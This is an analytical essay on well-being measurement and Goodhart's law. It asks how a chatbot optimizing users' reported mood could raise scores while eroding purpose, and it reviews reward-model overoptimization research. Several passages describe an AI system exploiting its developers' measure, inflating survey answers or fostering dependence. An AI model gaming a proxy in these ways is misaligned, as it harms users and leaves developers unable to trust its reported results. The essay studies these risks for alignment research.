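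In *Wellness as healthy functioning or wellness as happiness*, a reply to Kashdan and his coauthors, Ryan and Huta (2009) objected to reducing well-being to satisfaction and feelings. Their objection is partly a claim about what is good for people. No correlation could refute that claim, because even if two things went together in every person, only one of them might be worth having for its own sake.

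Smaller studies using ordinary scores find a more modest overlap. Mise and Busseri (2020), in *The full life revisited*, gave 325 Canadian students three hedonic and evaluative scales and two eudaimonic ones. The combined scores correlated at 0.54, and two factors fitted the answers far better than one. But the single factor failed because the two eudaimonic questionnaires overlapped heavily. Both ask about purpose and personal growth, so the second factor may partly reflect this repetition. The students' reasons for doing things overlapped much less than their well-being did. Seeking pleasure in the past week's activities correlated at only 0.19 with seeking to develop or do something worthwhile.

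### What questionnaires add to a correlation and take away

All these figures depend on how people fill in forms as well as on how their lives are going. Random error, such as a misread question or a careless click, lowers a correlation because it makes each score partly a matter of luck. Measuring both things the same way raises the correlation, an effect psychologists call method variance. If people answer both questionnaires in one sitting, some will choose high numbers for everything or try to make a good impression, which raises both of their scores.

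Suppose that happiness and purpose really correlate at 0.50. A researcher measures each with a questionnaire. On both, 60 percent of the variation in scores reflects the real thing, 15 percent reflects answering style and 25 percent is noise. Each person has the same answering style on both questionnaires, and it has nothing to do with how happy or purposeful they are. The correlation between the scores is:

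0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.45

The real link contributes 0.30 and answering style contributes 0.15, so the observed correlation is 0.45, which is slightly too low. The researcher corrects for noise in the usual way, dividing by 0.75, the share of the variation that isn't noise. This gives 0.60, which is too high because the correction removes the noise but not the effect of answering style. Latent correlations can be too high for the same reason, since a person's answering habits are part of what their scales have in common.

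Goodman and colleagues may have made this worse by putting every question on the same five-point scale, from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". They did it to save participants effort, and they acknowledge that participants who rushed through the online survey could have made the scores look more alike than they are.

Single scales also correlate far less closely than factors do. Joshanloo and Weijers (2019), in *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being*, report correlations for 3,988 American adults. Purpose in life correlated at 0.44 with both positive feelings and life satisfaction, while autonomy correlated at only 0.23 with life satisfaction. Correcting for noise, using the reliability of the two scales, raises the correlation between purpose and positive feelings to about 0.55. Before correction, the same correlation was 0.34 in Japan and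 0.36 in Iran.

The correlations of 0.55 and 0.96 differ mostly because the researchers correlated different things. A eudaimonic factor contains what purpose, growth, autonomy and the rest have in common, and leaves out whatever is specific to purpose. That is often an advantage for describing people in general, but a developer who wants an AI system to help people find purpose also cares about the parts of purpose that the factor leaves out.

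Method variance may not explain the strong links between feelings and life satisfaction. Researchers can reduce the influence of a person's answering style by asking friends or relatives to rate that person too. Replication Index's *Homo Hedonimus* (2022) reviews research on feelings and life satisfaction and finds stronger correlations in studies with several raters than in those that rely on self-ratings alone. A tendency to rate everything favorably inflates the correlations, but each rater's own errors lower them by more. The review's best estimate of the true correlation is 0.7, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.7, the balance of a person's feelings would account for about half of the variation in life satisfaction. How people's studies and romantic relationships are going, and how well they cope with their surroundings, also help predict satisfaction after taking feelings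 into account.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Tall adults tend to weigh more than short ones, but an adult who eats more will gain weight without getting any taller. The correlation describes how adults differ from one another, so it doesn't predict how height and weight will change when one of them eats more.

Well-being scores could easily work the same way. People differ in temperament, health and upbringing, and these lasting differences may affect how they feel, how they judge their lives and whether they have a sense of purpose. Let *C* be everything that raises a person's hedonic and eudaimonic scores equally, let *h* be whatever affects only the hedonic score, and let *u* be whatever affects only the eudaimonic one:

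hedonic score = *C* + *h*

eudaimonic score = *C* + *u*

If the three vary independently and the variance of *C* is 24 times that of *h* or *u*, the scores correlate at 24/25, or 0.96, the same as in the international study. Suppose someone finds a way to raise *h* alone. The hedonic score goes up and the eudaimonic score stays the same. The correlation of 0.96 doesn't make this improbable.

The result would not look strange in a survey either. In this example, people already differ in *h* by about 0.2 SD, so an action that raised someone's hedonic score by that much without raising their purpose score would leave them well within the ordinary range of combinations. Many real interventions have smaller effects. A system that optimizes a proxy selects actions, so how each measure responds to an action is much more informative than how people differ before anyone has acted.

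The correlation is still some evidence, because people may have high scores on both measures for causal reasons. If pleasant feelings help people find their lives meaningful, raising the first will raise the second. James Maddux, who accepts that the two kinds of measure capture the same state of mind, allows for this and for the reverse. Perhaps people become happy by doing the things on the eudaimonic lists, or perhaps naturally cheerful people choose to do them. "We simply don't know what causes what," Maddux writes in *Are There Different Types of Subjective Well-Being?*

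Laboratory work gives some support to the first of these possibilities. Disabato and colleagues cite a 2006 study by King and others in which people seemed to find more meaning in life when they were in a good mood during laboratory tasks. This is encouraging for a developer who uses mood as a proxy, but only if the participants had good reason to see their lives as more meaningful. They had done nothing new with their lives between moods. A good mood may help people notice meaning that was already there, or it may just make them answer more generously.

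### What moved when something changed

The best evidence comes from cases where chance or an experimenter changed people's circumstances. Few such cases exist, and they cover feelings and life satisfaction much better than purpose.

Lotteries come close to an experiment on the effects of money because luck decides who wins. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won little or nothing in the same lotteries. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by roughly 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

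This fits the pattern from the income surveys, and because the money came by luck, the result can't be explained by other differences between rich and poor people. The test of the hedonic side is imperfect, because people answering a mailed question about happiness in general probably make a judgment as well as report their feelings. Phone prompts might have shown a larger or smaller difference. The effect on satisfaction is also small. If it grows in proportion to the prize, winning $1 million would raise life satisfaction by about 0.4 SD, close to the average drop when people become unemployed.

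An earlier British paper, *Does Money Buy Happiness?*, reported larger effects. It followed about 9,000 people and found that a windfall of £50,000 (then about $75,000) went with an improvement in well-being of 0.1 to 0.3 SD in the following year. The difference from the Swedish result probably has more to do with methods than with people getting used to the money. The British windfalls included inheritances, which are less random than lottery prizes and often follow a death, and the Swedish winners' satisfaction did not decline with time.

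The evidence on other events is broader but less clear-cut. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined studies that followed people over time, with 313 samples and 65,911 participants. The studies covered four family events (marriage, divorce, bereavement and childbirth) and four work events, including losing a job and finding one. Most events affected evaluative measures more strongly, and more consistently across samples, than they affected feelings. The effects also did not match how desirable people assume each event to be.

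A single figure in standard deviations can't summarize eight events with different effects. Even for unemployment alone, the effects on feelings varied too widely for an average to be very informative. Events also tend to affect evaluations for longer than they affect feelings, as Buecker et al. (2023) note in their summary of this research. Most people's scores are fairly stable, but some changes last. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* describes how psychologists came to accept this through long-running studies of widowhood, divorce and unemployment. They had believed that people got used to almost anything and returned to their usual level of happiness.

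There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. People usually know about a wedding or a birth in advance, so their scores may start to change before the first survey. Feelings are also harder to measure with an annual questionnaire than satisfaction is, so measurement noise could partly explain a weaker effect on feelings.

*Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) is a meta-analysis of eudaimonic measures that tests whether people grow after major events. Earlier research had mostly asked people how much they thought they had changed, which is unreliable, so the meta-analysis used studies that had measured people repeatedly. Self-esteem, relationships and mastery tended to improve after both good and bad events, but meaning did not. However, in studies with a comparison group, people who hadn't been through the event often changed just as much. The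 eudaimonic measures therefore did not all change together, but it isn't clear that the events caused any of the changes.

The trial closest to a technology company's situation is about Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, published in 2020, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid a random group of American users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed up about an hour a day. By the end, the group scored 0.09 SD higher than the comparison group on an index of well-being. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety each improved by roughly 0.1 SD. The researchers also texted people during the trial to ask how they felt at that moment. These answers improved slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

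Here the evaluative and hedonic measures moved in the same direction and by similar amounts, at least when people looked back over the month. The weaker result for the text messages could mean that quitting Facebook changed how people summed up their month more than how they felt during it. It could also be noise, since both sets of results are compatible with a single modest effect. Participants knew what they had given up, and those who believed social media was bad for them may have expected to feel better. The closest measure to eudaimonic well-being, how much of the time people had been absorbed in doing something worthwhile, showed no clear change. The trial ended after four weeks, so nobody knows whether the benefits would have lasted.

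The largest disagreement in the trial was between people's well-being scores and their choices. The typical user wanted about $100 to stay off Facebook for four weeks, although staying off slightly improved the average participant's self-reported well-being. A company that judged its users' well-being by their wish to keep using the product would have been mistaken in this case, even though the measures of satisfaction and feelings agreed with each other.

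Across these studies, life satisfaction and feelings seldom moved in opposite directions on average. More often, one moved further than the other, or for longer. That divergence is smaller than a pessimist might expect, but larger than someone would expect if they took the correlation of 0.96 as a forecast. None of these changes came from someone searching for the action that would raise one measure the most.

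### Changes that move the answer

So far, a higher score has meant that something in the person's life got better. Scores can also rise when nothing has improved. The clearest example is a randomized trial of colonoscopy patients.

Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman published *Memories of colonoscopy* in 2003. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and at the time it was often painful. They knew from earlier work that people's memory of a painful episode depends heavily on its worst moment and its last moments, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. In the trial, doctors gave 682 patients either the normal procedure or a longer one, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time after finishing the examination. This was uncomfortable, but less painful than the examination itself.

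Patients who had the longer procedure reported less pain in the final moments, 1.7 out of 10 compared with 2.5. Afterwards they rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, 4.4 compared with 4.9, a difference of about 0.2 SD, judging by the sample size and reported significance level. Yet these patients had been through everything that the others had, plus some extra discomfort. Lengthening the procedure therefore made their day worse on a minute-by-minute hedonic measure but better on a remembered one.

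The effect on memory seems to have lasted. Over the following years (5.3 on average), the patients who had the longer procedure were more likely to return for another colonoscopy, with odds about 1.4 times as high. Since a colonoscopy can find cancer early, the extra unpleasant minutes may have been good for them. But that benefit would have come later, so the rating taken on the day could not have measured it. A company that scores its chatbot by how people feel when a conversation ends is relying on the same kind of rating, and a better ending could raise the score even if the rest of the conversation stayed the same or got worse.

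An answer can also change because the person has started to use the scale differently. Before his daughter was born, the new father might have rated his tiredness 10 after a late party. Four months later, he has been far more tired than that, and he would rate the same night a 6. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this a response shift. They have worried about it for decades because people who adjust to a serious illness may report the same score as before but mean something different by it.

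In symbols, an answer *R* depends on the person's actual state *L* and on the rule *f* by which they turn it into a number:

*R* = *f*(*L*)

An improvement in *R* may come from *L*, from *f*, or from both, so several earlier results are harder to interpret. If the Swedish winners became choosier as they got used to the money, their scores understate how much better they judged their lives by their old standards. When someone's score returns to its usual level after a divorce, they may have recovered, or they may have come to expect less. There is a similar ambiguity when someone's score rises after an adviser persuades them to compare themselves with people who are worse off. Whether that change of comparison is a trick or a kind of wisdom depends on one's theory of well-being. A life-satisfaction theorist might accept the new standard if it is authentically the person's own. A hedonist would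 want to know whether the person also felt better.

One check is to have people rate short descriptions of imaginary lives on the same scale before and after the change. If they rate the same imaginary person lower the second time, they have probably become stricter. This works only if they picture the same life each time, and it adds questions to surveys that are already long.

The philosopher Michael Plant offers a reasonable defense of ordinary scales, which should temper the worry. In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (and Other Subjective) Scales* (2020), he argues that people probably use them in much the same way because they want to be understood. On a scale from 0 to 10, a sensible respondent will, without being taught, take the ends to be roughly the worst and best that people really experience and treat the steps between as equal. This is the easiest way to make a number meaningful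 to a stranger. Individuals will differ, but in a large sample many of the differences should cancel out.

Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested whether the numbers carry that sort of information in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022). They used surveys from three countries, with about 700,000 observations over four decades, to see what people did after giving their answers. The less satisfied people were with a job, partner or neighborhood, the more likely they were to leave. The relationship was nearly a straight line, so moving from 3 to 4 on a scale changed the likelihood of leaving about as much as moving from 7 to 8. That would be surprising if everyone were using a private scale.

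This is good evidence that the answers are roughly comparable across a population. It is less reassuring when someone deliberately tries to raise those answers, because people in those surveys had no adviser influencing how they used the scale. But the link to behavior suggests a test. If a chatbot's users began to report being happier with their jobs but kept quitting at the same rate, the company would have reason to suspect that it had changed their answers more than their working lives.

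## What happens when one measure is maximized

A system maximizes a measure by comparing many possible actions and keeping those that score highest. A company does this by hand when it tries a hundred versions of a chatbot and releases the one whose users report the best mood. Training does it automatically, on a much larger scale. The effect on people's well-being depends on why the chosen actions score so well. They may be good for people, but their scores may also be high because of measurement errors or because the actions use up something the measure leaves out.

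### Picking the best of many options

Suppose a chatbot could advise the new father about his week in thousands of different ways. Let P be how pleasant each piece of advice would make his week, and let T be how much purpose it would give him. Put both on a standard scale, where 0 is the average piece of advice and 1 is one SD better. Suppose also that P and T are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve and that T rises with P along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If their correlation is *r*, advice that scores *p* on the proxy has an expected target score of:

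E[T | P = *p*] = *rp*

Only about one piece of advice in 30,000 is 4 SD above average on P. With a correlation of 0.9, its expected T is 3.6 SD above average. The father gets a little less purpose than the proxy score indicates, but far more than typical advice would give him. Actual values of T vary around 3.6 with an SD of √(1 − *r*²), or 0.44, so there is almost no chance that this advice is worse than average. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the expected T is 2, and the chance of a worse-than-average result is about 1 percent.

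As long as this picture holds, an imperfect correlation causes disappointment but no harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a more general version. They treat the proxy as the target plus an error, and they let the error depend on the target. Among options that score above some high threshold *m* on the proxy, the expected target is close to:

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

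Here *a* is the variance of the target, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is the covariance between them. If the target varies more than the error, the fraction is always positive, so a stricter threshold always improves the expected result.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the normal case "benign" because the law applies to it in only one sense. The correlation between P and T fades among the highest-scoring options, but T itself keeps rising. With an overall correlation of 0.9, for instance, the correlation within the top 1 percent of options is only about 0.54. A developer who compares a few excellent candidates may therefore find that the proxy hardly predicts which is best for users, but this isn't evidence that further optimization will hurt them.

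The *r* in these formulas is a correlation across the actions a system could take. The 0.96 from the international study is a correlation across people, so it is little help in estimating *r*.

### When errors can be very large

Extreme values are very rare on a bell curve, but some quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails, which means that extreme values are much more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the target and has a much heavier tail than the target does, the expected target eventually returns to the average for all options as the threshold on the proxy rises. This happens because a very high proxy score is then almost certainly due to a very large error, which carries no information about the target. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the target has no upper limit, the expected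 target rises without limit.

A simplified example shows how this could surprise a developer. Let P and T be jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, as before, except that one option in 10,000 contains a trick that adds 10 SD to P and nothing to T, for example a lead-in to the mood question that makes nearly everyone answer generously. A search through 1,000 options has only about a 10 percent chance of including the trick. Without it, the winning option has an expected T of about 2.9. A search through 100,000 options will almost certainly include the trick, probably in about ten options. The winner is then the best of those ten, with an expected T of about 1.4. The larger search produces a far higher proxy score but about half the benefit, and a developer who had tested only the smaller search would probably not have seen the trick.

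El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how the expected target changes as selection on a measure becomes stricter, for several kinds of error in the measure. When the target has a maximum and the error follows a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution, the expected target first rises and then falls sharply, back to where it started. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be in this case. If the measure and the target have a correlation of 0.9, it is unwise to narrow the options beyond about the top half. Safely choosing the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These strict limits depend heavily on the target having a maximum. In another example, where the target also has a heavy tail, though a thinner one than the error, the decline begins only when selection reaches about one option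 in four million.

It isn't obvious which case fits a chatbot. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score answers during training, and found the scores consistent with light tails. They also point out that a bounded score prevents the heavy-tailed failure. Answers to a life-satisfaction question are bounded, since nobody can answer more than 10, but the bound only limits how large an error can be. A trick that makes everyone answer 10 would still score higher than any real improvement that leaves some people at 8.

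Light tails don't guarantee a good result either if the error depends on the target. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors follow a bell curve and average zero at every level of the target, but only mediocre options have any error. Strong selection then favors mediocre options, because only they can score far above their true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse example, in which the errors have the heaviest tails where the target is lowest. The error still averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the target, yet strong optimization makes the expected target fall without limit. Something similar could happen with mood if the actions that most inflate people's answers, such as encouraging them to depend on the chatbot, are also the worst for them.

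El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a user whose stated tastes drift toward whatever an algorithm has already shown them. The measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, it correlated fairly well with the user's true satisfaction, at 0.8. But the algorithm that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it and only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available algorithm reached 56,539. The gap is this large partly because their formula for satisfaction rewards a near-perfect match enormously. They call the simulation suggestive, not compelling, which seems right. It does illustrate a weakness of testing on stored data, which doesn't show how a system changes the people who use it.

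Suppose P and T are on the same scale and never differ by more than *e* for any action the system could take. Then, however many actions the system searches, the one with the highest P has a T within 2*e* of the best possible, because P is at most *e* too high for that action and at most *e* too low for the best one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts an error with a known limit like this with one that only looks small on the examples someone has tested. Tests on a chatbot's ordinary conversations can show only that the error looks small in the conversations tested.

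Even a known limit on the error may be less reassuring than it sounds, because an error that looks small can be large compared with the best achievable result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy demonstrate this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026) with a small model that could describe a musician who dislikes auditions (−1 a day), loves performing (100 a day) and feels neutral otherwise. After each performance, the musician waits about 1,000 days for another audition. The best plan is to audition when possible and then perform, which averages about 0.1 a day.

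Suppose an AI system has watched the musician choose to audition and wrongly credits each audition with 5 instead of −1. If the musician can audition every day, the plan the system scores highest is to audition forever, which earns a proxy score of 5 a day but a true score of −1, the worst possible average. The error of 6 is small next to 100, but it is about sixty times the highest true score any plan could average per day. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this simple model, though they expect more realistic settings to share its two essential features, a very good state that people can't reach often and an unpleasant step toward it that they can repeat.

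### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy and its target can diverge, and chance error is only one of them.

Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall in the formula *rp*. Selecting for a high score on any imperfect proxy also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If a company tests fifty chatbot personalities on small groups of users and releases the one with the best mood scores, it should expect somewhat lower scores from the next group.

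In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to situations unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and target. A simple rule that fitted the ordinary range well may fail beyond it, or a different rule may apply past some boundary. Suppose an extra hour of rest improves working parents' mood and leaves their sense of purpose intact. If a system arranges ten extra hours, that pattern may not hold, because the parents may no longer be doing the things that gave them purpose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between estimating within a range of data and guessing beyond it. The change can be sudden as a system scales up, which makes it harder to anticipate than a regressional shortfall.

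Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure that is correlated with their goal but doesn't cause it. Good friendships, for example, may make people both cheerful and purposeful. A chatbot that cheers people up with jokes doesn't change their friendships, so it improves their mood but not their sense of purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how optimizing a learned score eventually hurts real quality, gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but a system that selects for length will get longer answers that are no better. The longer colonoscopy improved the remembered rating without making the examination any gentler. This is the most direct kind of Goodhart effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation.

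Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose an employer pays the makers of well-being apps based on user satisfaction. A company could earn more by recruiting people who are already satisfied, or by teaching its users that 9 is a normal answer. A capable AI system might exploit its developers' measure in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cautions that the patterns it found may not hold for such systems, since the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt this.

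### Trading away what the measure leaves out

None of this explains why a system would actively reduce someone's purpose to make their days more pleasant. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers an explanation based on limited resources.

They describe the world by a list of attributes, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. All of them are good, and each has a lowest possible value. The target T increases with every attribute. The proxy P increases with some of them and ignores the rest. Having more of any attribute costs something, and only states within the budget are feasible:

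*C*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≤ 0

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a state where P is as high as possible, every attribute that P ignores is at its minimum. To see why, suppose purpose is an ignored attribute and is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly leaves P unchanged and frees some resources. The system can use those to increase pleasant feelings, which raises P, so P was not as high as possible.

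One paper's example is a system that recommends content. Advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community all compete for users' limited attention. The designers reward only the first two because the others are harder to measure. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

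The new father's scarce resource is probably time, because an evening at the cinema is time away from his daughter. But the assumption that every attribute uses up a scarce resource is less convincing in other cases. An afternoon with her may be pleasant partly because he finds it worthwhile. If purpose makes pleasant feelings easier to produce, removing it frees no resources, and a system that maximized pleasant feelings would preserve some purpose as a means to them. In the diary studies, meaning and pleasure seemed to compete at work, but less so during time with children.

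The theorem also doesn't establish that T falls, because the gains from maximizing the proxy might outweigh the loss from minimizing the ignored attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that, for any standard one sets, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that standard. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy can push T below any level, provided that some ignored attribute can fall far enough.

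The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this condition is too weak, because an ignored attribute may have a fairly high minimum, which stops the harm early. He also finds it too strong, because it excludes any target with a lowest possible value. This restriction is awkward for well-being research. Average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 can't fall below 0, so the condition rules it out as a target, even though a badly chosen proxy could still lower it.

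Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible state where T is highest, at least one attribute the proxy ignores is above its minimum. In other words, the best attainable life includes some of what the proxy leaves out. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy never gives the best result, although it may still improve on the present.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some ignored attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this implies that T must end up lower than it started. Neth defends the condition by arguing that the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded, so removing something valuable from it would make it worse, whatever people gained in return.

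Actual Balance has the advantage of requiring people only to rank some lives as better than others, without putting numbers on purpose and pleasure or adding them up. But people who disagree about well-being will disagree about whether it holds. Someone will accept it if they think that losing all sense of purpose would make the father's life worse than it is now, however much fun he had. A hedonist might not, because hedonists think purpose matters only insofar as it makes people feel better.

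### A worked example

Neth illustrates these conditions with happiness and beauty, but the same numbers work for pleasant feelings and purpose. Let *x* be how pleasant someone's life feels and *y* how much purpose it has, with neither able to fall below 0. The target counts both equally and the proxy counts only the first:

T = *x* + *y*

P = *x*

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The last line is the budget. Each extra point of either good uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so a very high level of one takes up a large share of it. The best feasible life is balanced, with *x* and *y* both about 3.32 and T about 6.64.

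Suppose a person starts at (2, 2), where T is 4 and 8 of the 20 units in the budget are used. The system raises *x* and leaves *y* alone until the budget runs out at (4, 2), where T is 6. From then on, it can raise *x* only by lowering *y*, and it does so until *y* reaches 0 and *x* reaches 4.25.

| Pleasant feelings (P) | Purpose | Target (T) | Share of the proxy's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
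| 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0% |
| 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 44% |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 89% |
| 4.10 | 1.51 | 5.61 | 93% |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 98% |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 100% |

The entire fall in T occurs in the last 11 percent of the proxy's gain. Until then, T rises by exactly as much as P. A developer who measured T perfectly at every step would see no sign of the coming fall, and measuring purpose separately wouldn't help, because it stays at 2 throughout this period. As soon as the budget runs out, the next small gain in pleasant feelings reduces purpose by four times as much, and by the end the loss is nineteen times the gain.

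The person still finishes slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4, so Actual Balance fails here even though Minimal Balance holds. Someone who began at (3, 3), with a T of 6, would finish at the same point and be clearly worse off. In this model, the same system can slightly help people whose lives are going badly and harm those whose lives are going well. The second person would also get an earlier and gentler warning because they have less slack. If the system again raises *x* alone for as long as it can, their T starts to fall after 47 percent of the proxy's gain, and falls slowly at first.

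This path is an assumption, however. The theorem concerns only where the system ends up, and Neth assumes nothing about how it gets there. Suppose the system starts from (2, 2) again, but its first change raises *x* to 2.1 and eliminates purpose. It might do this by recommending only entertainment, although the person had time for purposeful activity too. T drops from 4 to 2.1 in the first 4 percent of the proxy's gain, then recovers to 4.25 as *x* keeps rising. On a third path, *x* rises and *y* falls in a straight line, and T rises slowly throughout. All three paths begin and end at the same points, but the first gives a late warning, the second an immediate one and the third none.

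Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an ignored attribute only when doing so increases the proxy. This assumption leads to the first path. It plausibly describes a system that has learned to avoid waste, but the proxy doesn't require it. A system indifferent to people's sense of purpose has no reason to protect it or to destroy it needlessly, so it could affect it early on as a side effect. A developer would be fortunate to see this happen.

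### When a warning would come early

Developers are most likely to get early warning when the gap between P and T grows steadily. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.9, the expected shortfall is 0.1 SD when the proxy is 1 SD above average and 0.4 SD when it is 4 SD above, so results under weak optimization predict results under strong optimization. Causal failures should also appear early, provided the developer runs an experiment and measures more than the proxy. For example, a chatbot that lifts people's mood without affecting their sense of purpose will do so from its first small improvement. Harm from displaced activities also appears sooner among users who are already short of time, because almost any extra entertainment displaces something else.

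The warning is likely to be missing when there is slack to use up first, when a harmful trick is too rare for a limited search to find, when the relationship between mood and purpose changes abruptly outside familiar conditions, or when the harm takes time to appear. Neth notes that the consequences of optimizing a proxy may be delayed, and other events may raise or lower the target in the meantime. If a sense of purpose takes six months to erode, a six-week trial will miss most of the damage even if it begins on the first day.

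A carefully chosen proxy can make early results less informative. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most to T for the resources they use, and the system is efficient, small increases in P are sure to increase T. Good results are therefore to be expected when optimization is weak, whether or not the proxy fails later. They propose updating the proxy as circumstances change, which depends on people being able to tell which attributes matter most at each stage. Neth's simpler proposal is to stop when things get worse, which also depends on people noticing the decline.

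In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't calculate in advance the point where further optimization does harm. Developers would need to know the tail of the error, which requires knowing the true goal, and nobody can write that goal down. Maier, Maier and David think such a point is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and they call for a limit on optimization. Their argument that the point can't be calculated is persuasive, but the claim that it is the default goes further than the mathematics, which covers particular distributions and doesn't establish which of them describes real systems.

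Even if nobody can calculate the breaking point, a separating case could show what a system is optimizing. In the worked example, a developer could offer a system at (2, 2) two feasible improvements, (3, 2) with a T of 5 and (2, 3.5) with a T of 5.5. A system that follows the proxy will choose (3, 2).

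## How the gap grew with optimization strength in experiments

In theory, as a system gets better at raising its proxy, the target can fall late, early or never. To test what happens in practice, researchers need one score to train the system and a second, which only they see, to serve as the true score. One 2022 paper found that the true score peaked and then declined smoothly, while another from that year found that it could collapse without warning. Experiments from 2026 complicate both findings, especially on whether larger models do worse.

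### A smooth rise and fall

Tracking a gradual decline in quality takes many human judgments, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model in place of people. Their "gold" model, whose scores they treated as the truth, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, a rough guide to its size). They then trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer, and used these as proxies.

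The researchers optimized each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model wrote *n* answers to a question and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself, using the proxy score as the reward.

One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are this erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in the average over many questions.

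To measure how far optimization had moved the system, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

KL = average of log(*p*new / *p*old)

Here *p*new and *p*old are the probabilities that the optimized system and the original model give to an answer, and the average is over the optimized system's answers. KL is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the system concentrates on answers that the original model rarely gave. For best-of-*n* selection it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

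- **Best-of-*n*:** R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α governs the early gain and β the later loss. In the best-of-*n* case, the gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

α − 2β*d* = 0, so *d* = α/(2β)

The gain at the peak is α²/(4β), and it falls to zero at twice the peak's distance. For reinforcement learning, the same step gives a peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

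The table works through the best-of-*n* formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.02 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing from 10 answers gives most of the available gain, and the decline after the peak is slow. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence, but it also reaches its peak at a larger one, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same optimization strength under both methods.

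The proxy score keeps rising roughly linearly with *d*, both before and after the gold score peaks. Because α and β describe the gold score, a developer who sees only the proxy score can't calculate where the peak is or notice passing it.

A developer who can measure the gold score under weak optimization is much better placed to predict it under stronger optimization. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to *n* = 60,000. The curve begins to bend early. In the invented example, the gain at 10 answers is already 24 percent below what the initial slope would give. But detecting a bend of that size takes precise measurements, and surveys of people's lives are rarely that precise.

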